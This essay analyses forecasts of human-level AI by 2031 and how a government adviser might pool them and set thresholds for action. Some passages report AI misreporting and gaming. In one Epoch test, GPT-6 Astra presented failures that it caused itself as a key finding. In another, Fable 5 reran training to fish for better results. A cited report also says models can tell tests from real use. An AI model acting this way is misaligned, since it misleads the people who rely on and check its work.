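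A wide spread of forecasts can also arise when one person knows a great deal and the others don't. Kelly's view allows for this. It holds that an even split in opinion should make people less confident than the evidence alone would, but that strong evidence still counts.

Disagreement even makes pooling more useful. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. For any group, the score of the mean forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts, which measures how far they spread:

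(*p* − *x*)<sup>2</sup> = average of (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *x*)<sup>2</sup> − average of (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *p*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *p* is the mean forecast and *x* is the outcome. For Maya, Tom and Irene the last term is about 0.039. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, their average score will be 0.097 and the mean forecast will score 0.058. If it has, the figures will be 0.617 and 0.578 (all calculated). Either way, the adviser who uses 24% will do better than one who picks a forecaster at random, and the further apart the three forecasts are, the more she gains. Irene would beat the mean if AI hasn't arrived and Maya would beat it if it has, but in 2026 the adviser can't tell which of them to pick.

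## Testing whether a near-term forecast may be dismissed

Pooling gave Irene's 2% the same weight as Maya's 50%. Some sceptics would give a lower probability than Irene and tell the government to leave human-level AI by 2031 out of its plans. Whether the adviser may give the same advice depends on the sceptics' arguments, and averaging probabilities doesn't take those into account.

### Something essential is missing

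Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, both think language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they grow. Marcus argues that they imitate patterns in their training data and fail on problems that depart from those patterns. LeCun argues that a system that learns mainly from text never acquires a working model of the physical world, and cannot plan well without one. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. By that definition, a machine can become very good at familiar tasks through enormous amounts of training and still have little intelligence.

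If they are right, researchers still have to discover something, and nobody can schedule a discovery. In April 2025, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that there would be no AGI on 1 January 2030. The user thought that AGI needed several deep breakthroughs, that these could easily take decades, and that there was no sign of them.

LeCun has also put part of his case mathematically. Suppose a system has a chance *e* of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. Its chance of getting through *n* steps is then

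(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An AI system with a 1% chance of error at each step completes a 100-step task without error 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts (calculated).

This predicts that AI will do far worse on long tasks than on short ones. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues tested the prediction in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), using more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. They gave examples of the tasks to 41 language models and asked people with experience of each job whether a manager would accept the results without edits. They judged 60% of the results acceptable. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. If errors compounded as in the formula, and a task ten times as long had ten times as many steps, a model that succeeded at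 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 0.6% of ten-hour tasks (calculated).

So the strict version of the argument fails for this kind of work, perhaps because models can correct some of their mistakes. On METR's software tasks, however, success does fall steeply as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues also left out purely physical tasks and kept only those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%, so their results don't show how soon AI could do nursing or bricklaying.

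The sceptics' favourite test now supports near-term forecasts. In 2025 the forum user pointed out that the best systems scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people can solve and that Chollet meant as a low bar. The user added that a high score within a few years would show some progress, but that even 100% would not show that a system was AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* a score of 99.9% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3. According to the software company MindStudio, OpenAI's chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. MindStudio also reported that the team behind the puzzles called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

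The forum user had a good reply to results like this. A chart of computers' skill at go would have risen steeply from 2015 to 2017, and nobody now thinks it measured progress towards AGI. The user thought a much better sign would be AI replacing people in several kinds of job for which nobody can write step-by-step instructions.

### Slow spread and unreliable forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that its effects will take decades to unfold, because businesses have to find uses for an invention, reorganise around it and learn to trust it where mistakes are dangerous.

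Most of this argument is about adoption, and Sarma and colleagues list the speed of adoption as a separate dispute from what AI will be able to do. But slow adoption could also limit what AI can do. Much of what a good teacher or site manager knows isn't written down, and AI may be able to learn it only by doing the job. In mathematics and programming, a model can make thousands of attempts and check each one. Progress in fields such as biology, however, may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

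Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate objection to forecasts of unprecedented events, which they made in 2024 about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argued that a probability needs support from a record of similar events, an accepted theory or a forecaster with proven skill at that sort of question, and they found none of these for extinction. The objection is weaker for human-level AI, because forecasters can at least test themselves on the smaller steps towards it. It still partly applies, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

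In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that applying one name to systems that play chess, predict protein shapes and translate text is part of the marketing. Someone who agrees may think that a date for human-level AI doesn't refer to any specific event. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Paul's forecast, because he defines the event by the tasks that fill paid working hours, which any mixture of machines could do.

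The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a narrower claim, that AI will improve itself faster and faster. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that this claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. He also points out that good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, and that one slow step can hold up a whole research process.

### How AI does at real work

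Epoch AI has provided some of the best evidence for the sceptics by testing whether AI can do its staff's jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the test if a person had submitted it. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

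The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met the staff standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Models may be meeting the easy requirements first, so the October score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. But the test also makes AI look worse by leaving out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that AI has mastered, AI will tend to fail everything that remains, however much work it has already taken over. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects to grow as AI passes the standard on more tasks. In an earlier trial, AI failed at every task that the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand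 over, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, at least as well as the professional who was paid to do them. The best system managed 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Fable 5 later managed 15.8%. This is close to the evidence the forum user asked for, and it is also mixed, since AI still fails most projects but its success rate has risen about sixfold (calculated).

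METR has also begun to test judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that AI is still improving exponentially on tasks that can be checked automatically. AI did worse when METR asked it to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of its designs useful. METR does rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year ago. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

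### How much AI research AI now does

Near-term forecasters have an answer to all these failures. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, today's weaknesses may not last long.

Chan and colleagues' most striking figure comes from Anthropic, where the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, date the start of the rise to February and add that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase. People still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions.

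A straight line through 1% in March and 26% in August reaches 100% in November 2027 (calculated). Lifland and colleagues extend Anthropic's figures and also get late 2027 for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. But a few months of one company's self-reported data can't show whether the linear trend will continue, and the work people still do may be the hardest to automate. Measures of activity can also mislead. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

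METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before is more useful, because it concerns results. The baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

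Epoch AI's test of research ability gave a much less impressive result. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 found nothing useful.

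Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A researcher using these models would have to check everything they reported, so the models would save less time. Newer models failed to match the human method even though they had probably seen it in their training data, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been "exceptionally fast".

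Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the popular charts of AI progress are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the task length that METR's extended trend predicts for current AI with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the predicted length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The time lag this gap represents depends on how fast AI is improving at real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as in METR's original chart, AI will reach the length the chart gives for today in about 20 months. If it doubles once a year, that will take about five years. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted. That supports him, though the record is as short as the one behind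 Anthropic's 26%.

Chan and colleagues also address Thorstad's demand for evidence of runaway growth. They compare the extra research AI can do as it improves with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and express the result as a number, *r*. Once AI research is fully automated, progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half.

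This is real evidence, but it would be odd to call it extraordinary.

  

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they lack direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow things down. Several of them work for OpenAI or Anthropic.

But Paul's forecast doesn't depend on runaway growth. Mertens and colleagues extend the recent trend without acceleration and find that by 2030 AI would do most of their text-based tasks acceptably 88–97% of the time. They treat this as an upper bound, since progress may slow. Thorstad's objection therefore counts much more against forecasts for 2027 than against a 30% chance by the end of 2031.

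### From 20% to 1%

Suppose the adviser has weighed the evidence for early arrival and stands at 20% (assumed). To dismiss Paul's forecast as less than 1% likely, she needs evidence against it with a Bayes factor of about 25. The factor depends on where she starts:

| Probability before the sceptics' evidence | Bayes factor needed to reach 1% (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 1.3% (her historical prior) | 1.3 |
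| 8% (implied by LEAP) | 9 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 30% (Paul) | 42 |

A factor of 25 is very hard to get from something AI can't do yet. Even if the failure were certain in a world where human-level AI won't arrive by 2031, it would need to have at most a 1 in 25 (4%) chance in a world where it will. So for any failure, the adviser can ask a sceptic whether they would be at least 96% sure that AI could already do the task in 2026 if human-level AI were coming by 2031.

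Failure at Epoch's office tasks is surely not enough to dismiss a near-term forecast, because AI could fail them all today and still have five years to improve. Assume that such failures are 65% likely at this stage if human-level AI will arrive by 2031, and 95% likely if it won't. By Bayes' rule, they lower her 20% estimate to about 15%. If AI's failure to invent a training method were equally strong and independent evidence, the same calculation would lower her estimate to about 10%. But both failures reflect the same weakness at open-ended work, so their combined effect is smaller.

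Marcus and LeCun could fairly say that their case rests on a theory of what intelligence requires, and that a list of failures understates it. The adviser then has to ask how sure she is of the theory. If she gives it a probability *c*, and it rules out human-level AI by 2031, her overall probability is

(1 − *c*) × *q*,

where *q* is the probability she would give if the theory were wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of the theory, and would otherwise accept Paul's 30%, is still at 3%. The table shows other combinations (all calculated):

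| Confidence that it is impossible by 2031 | Otherwise 5% | Otherwise 30% | Otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |
| 97% | 0.15% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

She has to be about 97% sure to get below 1% if the alternative is Paul's figure, and a little over 80% sure if it is Ruth's 5%.

The theory also has to cover more than language models. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that language models will never be enough and 80% sure that nobody will find a substitute by 2031. Human-level AI by then is ruled out with a probability of only 76%. If it has a 30% chance of arriving in the remaining cases, its overall chance is about 7%. LeCun has founded a company to develop the kind of AI he thinks is needed. The AAAI survey's question about scaling up current approaches doesn't cover such substitutes either.

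Confidence in a theory should also change when AI does something the theory made unlikely. Suppose the person who was 90% sure thinks this year's mathematical proofs were ten times as likely if the theory is wrong as if it is right. Her confidence would fall to 47%, and her probability of human-level AI by 2031 would rise from 3% to about 16%. Marcus could reply that proofs can be checked automatically, so they were never good evidence about judgement. If he is right, the factor is much closer to one than the ten assumed here, and an adviser who isn't sure should choose a factor in between.

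Several obstacles together can justify more confidence than any one alone. If there are three independent reasons to think near-term human-level AI is impossible, each 70% likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 97% (calculated). But the sceptics' arguments don't combine in this way. Slow adoption mostly doesn't affect what AI can do, and the claim that forecasts are unreliable gives no reason to expect a late date.

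Slow adoption is a strong argument against forecasting that AI will soon do most paid work, which is different from forecasting that it will be able to. Suppose a labour minister asks whether AI will be doing most paid work by the end of 2031. If we assume a 20% chance that AI will be able to do that work and, if it can, a 5% chance that employers will adopt it in the time left, the chance of both works out to 1%. She could reasonably dismiss that forecast while the security minister takes Paul's seriously.

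### Confident forecasts of early arrival

In July 2026 Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) disputes this. In September the newsletter Latent Space shortened Brockman's more careful words about the "AGI era" to "AGI is here". If these statements mean that AI can already do most human work, Epoch's results justify dismissing them. If we assume that the best public models would have a 2% chance of failing all of Epoch's tasks if human-level AI were already on sale, and a 95% chance otherwise, even someone who started out 50% confident in the claim should drop to about 2% (calculated). The same failures barely affect a forecast for 2031, because they count against a claim only to the extent that it implies AI should have succeeded by now.

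Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 is harder to judge. An estimate based on the number of years since 1956 gives about a 0.3% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Raising that to 35% requires a Bayes factor of about 200, and raising it to 65% requires nearly 700 (all calculated). The rapid progress of 2026 provides a good part of the evidence needed, but their biggest single source was METR's report, and most of that report's evidence is secret.

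Their own model is also a reason for caution, since in August it put the chance of the speed-up they infer from that report below 4%. Either the model was wrong or the inferred speed-up is too high. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it was real, and 10% of the time if the true one was smaller. Someone who fully trusted the model would then move from 4% to only 20% (calculated). One of their new forecasts instead keeps the model but uses only the simulated futures that match the speed-up, which gives a median of February 2027 for an AI that could replace human researchers. That date therefore assumes a speed-up that was very unlikely under the model. They may well be right that the model was too slow, and they are looking for the reason, but a model that needed such a large correction after three months doesn't justify much confidence in a particular year.

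Doubt about a model also limits how high a probability someone can justify. Someone who is 90% sure of a model that makes human-level AI by 2031 certain, and who otherwise accepts Ruth's 5%, can claim at most 90.5% (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 5%). To claim 99%, they would need to be about 99% sure of the model.

A more modest argument for early dates is that AGI could easily be two to five years away, since nobody knows what general intelligence requires. But for the same reason, it could be fifty years away. This ignorance means the adviser can't rule out an early date, and her historical prior of 1% to 3% already allows for one.

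### Which dismissals survive

Anyone whose estimate is near the adviser's 20%, or even Paul's 30%, can say that human-level AI is more likely to come after 2031 than before, but Paul already agrees with that.

Fewer people can defend the claim that the chance is below 1%. Someone who starts from history alone and thinks the recent evidence for early arrival is worth almost nothing needs hardly any further evidence to make it. The same is true of someone who is about 97% sure of a theory that rules out every route to human-level AI by 2031. A robotics engineer might also reach it by considering physical work. Suppose she gives AI a 20% chance of mastering office work by then and, if it does, only a 5% chance that robots would also be ready to do the physical jobs that Paul's definition requires. Multiplying the two gives 1%. She would have to defend the 5%, and she couldn't use it to dismiss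 a forecast about office work. The adviser has none of these grounds. She isn't 97% sure of any theory of intelligence, and the experts she has consulted disagree about which one is right.

A person can consistently refuse to give any probability, as long as they don't also call early arrival unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to refuse, for a serious reason. An invented number can do more harm than none, because officials may treat 20% as a measurement, forget who made it up, and spend money when it rises to 25%. This objection also applies to the adviser's calculations, since she had to assume how likely Epoch's results would be in each case.

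She can answer part of it by changing her assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. She assumed that AI's failures at Epoch were 65% likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2031. If she lowers this to 30%, her starting estimate of 20% falls to about 7%, and if she lowers it to 10%, the estimate falls to about 3%. Neither result is reliable, but both are above 1%. The starting estimate matters more. If she keeps the 65% and starts from 3%, she ends at about 2%, and if she starts from 1.3%, she ends just below 1% (all four results are calculated). She should therefore tell the minister that the case against dismissal depends on giving some weight to what AI has done recently, and avoid reporting any of the results to the nearest percentage point.

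The last form of dismissal, that the subject deserves no attention now, depends on more than the probability that human-level AI will arrive soon. Slow adoption of AI can justify waiting before a government retrains millions of workers, but it gives much less reason to delay work on security.

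## Choosing a default view and acting on it

The adviser has no good grounds for dismissing human-level AI by the end of 2031, but she still has no figure to plan with. She needs a *default view*, a probability distribution over arrival dates that someone without special knowledge should use unless they can state a reason to depart from it.

### Candidate defaults

A broad expert survey is the easiest default to defend. Nobody can accuse the adviser of choosing experts who agree with her, and another official who consulted the same survey would get roughly the same answer. LEAP's spring survey implies about an 8% chance that human-level AI will arrive by her deadline. But the panel answered before the autumn's news, and AI experts have mostly underestimated recent progress.

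A pooled forecast draws on more kinds of evidence. Suppose she combines the panel's 8% with Ord's 20% and a figure for Lifland and his colleagues, who expect AI much sooner. Their published forecast assumes that nobody slows development and covers only white-collar work, so she allows for a slowdown and for physical jobs and sets their figure at 40% by the end of 2031 (assumed). The median of the three is 20%, the geometric mean of odds is about 20%, and the mean is 23%. With 25% or 60% in place of 40%, the mean would be 18% or 29%, but the median would still be 20% (all calculated).

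She could instead follow whoever has been most accurate. On AI test scores and revenue, those have recently been the people who expected fast progress. Counting Lifland and his colleagues twice raises the mean to 27% (calculated), and following them alone gives 40%. Some evidence suggests that such records last. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept predicting scores that were too low. But accuracy on test scores and revenue may not carry over to forecasts about most paid work, and a group chosen for its recent accuracy will include some people who were lucky.

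Suspending judgement avoids these choices and any invented number, but in practice it usually means doing nothing. The adviser can keep these advantages and still act by using a range, from the panel's 8% to the specialists' 40%, and checking whether each decision would be the same across it.

The pooled 20% is the best of these defaults for someone in her position, because it depends least on any one group being right. For later dates, she puts the median in the early 2040s and gives a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2070 or never. Both figures are assumptions that fall between Ord's forecast and the panel's.

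Someone may depart from this default if they know something the pooled forecasters don't. A robotics engineer with unpublished results from building sites might go well below 20%, and an official who has seen a company's confidential figures might go well above it. New evidence can also justify a change, as can learning that one of the forecasts was about a different event. Anyone who departs from the default should say which input they would change and by how much. A striking demonstration or a failure is not a reason to depart if all the forecasters already knew about it.

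### Broad timelines

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that everyone should have a wide probability distribution over arrival dates. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think that well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see the question more clearly, but between equals, the other person does so half the time. Most of those who disagree have wide distributions too. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave very different median dates for AI that could replace people in 99% of remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks mixing the three distributions would be a reasonable choice.

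Ord's first argument depends on who counts as an equal, which people dispute. His second is stronger, but it can weaken as forecasts change. He quotes a median of 2030 for Kokotajlo, who has since brought his dates forward, so some of the overlap may have gone.

Ord wants governments to hedge against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability would justify, because they will be least prepared for it. He also wants people to take late arrival seriously. By 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, double-digit unemployment and a very different public mood, so rules written for today's companies may not suit the new circumstances. Slow projects can still be worthwhile. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord's figures imply a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book's expected value is still 80% of what it would otherwise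 be.

The usual reply is that effort has most effect if AI comes soon, since so few people are working on the problem now. Ord accepts this, and says it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Suppose a year's work on AI safety does three times as much good if human-level AI arrives by 2031. At a probability of 20%, early arrival accounts for

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

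of the good the work can be expected to do. If half the projects would finish too late in that case, the share falls to 27% (the multiples are assumed and the results calculated). The reply can therefore justify giving early arrival up to about twice the attention that its probability suggests. It doesn't make early arrival any more likely, and an adviser who divides her budget by the 43% should still tell the minister 20%.

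Ord thinks the people already working on AI risk hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it, but that governments do far too little. The reply is therefore stronger for the adviser than for a specialist choosing a career.

### When a measure is worth its cost

The burden for action depends on money and harm as well as probability. In the simplest case, a government should prepare when

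*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of human-level AI by the deadline, *L* is the loss the measure would avert if it arrives, and *C* is the cost of the measure. With a cost of 1 and an averted loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

*L* is only the part of the loss that this measure prevents. If the country would lose 500 by being unprepared and the measure prevents a tenth of that, *L* is 50. Sarma and colleagues think officials have often ignored forecasts partly because officials who know that some event has a 20% chance still know little about whether a particular action would help.

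Every candidate default easily passes a 2% threshold. But the formula leaves out most of what goes wrong when a government prepares for something that doesn't happen. The government may have to pay to cancel contracts. Rules written in a hurry can stay in force for decades, and Sarma and colleagues list some of the damage they can do: compliance costs that large companies can bear but start-ups can't, obstacles to openly shared software, limits on using AI for defence, and research that never begins. Another harm is lost credibility, and Ord expects some of this in 2027 because many people heard the *AI 2027* scenario described as a firm prediction.

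If *F* is the total of these extra costs, which arise only when human-level AI doesn't arrive by the deadline, the government should act when

*p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which means when

*p* > (*C* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*).

Suppose the harm from cancelled contracts is 1, from bad rules that persist 6 and from lost credibility 3, so that *F* is 10. The threshold then rises from 2% to 11/60, or about 18%. An adviser who relies on the survey's 8% should reject the measure, while one who uses the pooled 20% should accept it by a small margin.

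She can also change the measure. If the rules expire after three years unless parliament renews them, the damage from bad rules might fall from 6 to 1. That lowers *F* to 5 and the threshold to about 11%. Adding the expiry date strengthens the case for the rules as much as evidence that raised the probability by several points, and it is much easier to get than such evidence.

The same calculation separates measures that are cheap and easy to reverse from those that are expensive or lasting (all costs are assumed and all thresholds calculated):

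| Measure | *C* | *L* | *F* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small team to track what AI can do in public services | 1 | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Security staff with access to unreleased models | 2 | 60 | 1 | 5% |
| Emergency income support, written into law but not switched on | 2 | 40 | 1 | 7% |
| Binding rules for AI companies that expire after three years | 1 | 50 | 5 | 11% |
| The same rules without an expiry date | 1 | 50 | 10 | 18% |
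| Retraining a tenth of the workforce now | 20 | 50 | 5 | 45% |

Anywhere in the adviser's range of 8% to 40%, the first three measures are worth their cost and mass retraining is not. Her choice of default matters only for the decision about the binding rules.

This method can become useless when the claimed loss is enormous, because it then justifies almost any measure. If somebody claims that a measure costing 1 would avert a loss of a million, a probability of one in a million is enough to justify it. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the difference in costs to defend nearly any amount of precaution. The adviser should therefore ask for evidence that the measure would avert the loss, and compare the measure with other uses of the money.

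### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. These two risks are *F* and *L*, respectively, in the adviser's formula.

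Waiting for conclusive data is risky because it may never come. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. They make no policy recommendations, and the dilemma of whether to act early or wait for better evidence isn't by itself a reason to do either. It is a reason to adopt measures that produce evidence, such as access to unreleased models.

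Sarma and colleagues go further and advise governments. They present the familiar argument that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared, and the case against giving it too much weight, without fully siding with either. They favour measures that do reasonably well in many possible futures. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination, which would be useful whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only if it comes early, such as strict safety rules that take effect soon, or only if it comes late, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs. They want governments to state openly the timeline each policy is based on, and to revisit it.

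They also match each kind of policy to a different kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, including in unreleased systems, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages, but only if the government has already built the means to deliver it, which takes years of legislation and administration.

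RAND discloses that language models drafted most of this review, with people directing, checking and revising it. The review's advice should therefore be judged more by its reasons than by RAND's name. Its advice to match policies to evidence is well reasoned, because AI can be dangerous before anyone sells it but can't replace workers until firms use it.

Some people conclude that timelines hardly affect what should be done. The review comes close to this view when it says that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little practical effect, and that the question for policy is how to prepare for a range of futures. The adviser's table partly supports this, because four of her six decisions are the same at 8% and at 40%.

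But timelines matter a lot for measures that take time to set up. Suppose an income-support scheme takes three years to build and the 20% chance is spread evenly over the five years to the end of 2031. At four percentage points a year, 12 of the 20 points fall before the scheme is ready. The scheme may still be worth building for later years, but if the minister is mainly worried about the next three, simpler payments that the government could start within months would protect people better. Sarma and colleagues say that on the shortest timelines most of their research agenda would come too late, and they advise starting with what governments can do quickly. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human researchers to arrive in 2027. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which few people who expected such AI in 2045 would ask for today.

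### Revising the default after one result

A default is useful only if new evidence can change it. The LEAP panel's forecast about software tasks shows how to do this.

That forecast was about METR's *80% time horizon*, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a model will succeed 80% of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

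Suppose the adviser had begun her work on the day the survey opened, with two hypotheses taken from *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the speed of this trend. The post estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Starting from 1.5 hours, horizons would reach about 3.2 hours by the end of 2026 with threefold annual growth, and about 7.5 hours with tenfold growth (both calculated). The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours was therefore close to the result she would expect if growth had already returned to its older, slower pace.

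She gives the fast hypothesis a 40% chance. If it is true, she thinks human-level AI by the end of 2031 is 35% likely, and if the slow one is true, 10% (all assumed). Her overall probability is

0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%.

Then the May result arrives. Smooth growth would have brought the figure only to about 1.6 or 1.7 hours by that date (calculated), so the result was surprising on either hypothesis. But companies release models in jumps, and a big jump is more likely when the underlying pace is fast. Assume that a result above three hours by 8 May was 30% likely if progress was fast and 10% likely if it was slow. The Bayes factor is 3, which gives:

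- odds of fast progress before the result: 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67
- odds after it: 0.67 × 3 = 2, or a probability of 67%
- chance of human-level AI by the end of 2031: 0.67 × 35% + 0.33 × 10% = about 27%.

The result raises her probability from 20% to 27%. If no such model had appeared by 8 May, the same assumptions would have lowered it to about 18.5% (calculated). Anyone who would raise their estimate after a jump has to lower it at least slightly if the jump doesn't come. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that very fast progress might have produced a horizon of eight hours by then, at a 50% success rate. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. By the adviser's method, this shortfall should have shifted people's estimates towards slower progress.

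Measurement error makes the May result less informative. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, and an increase of 0 to 50% is hard to rule out. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect both the 1.5-hour and the 3-hour-6-minute figures in much the same way, though, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The adviser can therefore trust the growth in horizons more than their level. If she still thinks the jump could be partly noise and cuts the Bayes factor to 1.5, she ends at 22.5% instead of 27% (calculated).

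Even a perfectly measured time horizon is limited evidence about most paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are much tidier than ordinary work. The task times are also based on how long someone new to the project would take, which is longer than an experienced colleague would need. This is why the adviser gave only a 35% chance of human-level AI by her deadline even if the fast hypothesis is true.

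She should not add this update to her default in December. Lifland and his colleagues had known the May result for six months when they published their latest forecast, so her pooled 20% already includes some of it.

### Triggers set in advance

After a surprising result, people can change their minds about what such a result would mean. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and had lowered, from three years to one, the 80% horizon he thought an AI would need to automate coding. He may well have been right, and he was open about the change. But it moved his forecast for automated coding earlier without any new horizon measurement, and by August Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to automated coding. Sceptics can make the opposite change by deciding, once AI passes a test, that the test never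 measured anything important.

Cotra's January forecast shows the advantage of committing beforehand. Her median for the 50% horizon was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. When she changed her mind in March, readers could see what she was revising and by how much.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if, for example, AI completes multi-week software projects without human help or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

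Neither had clearly happened by December. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2 on tasks with checkable answers but still thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

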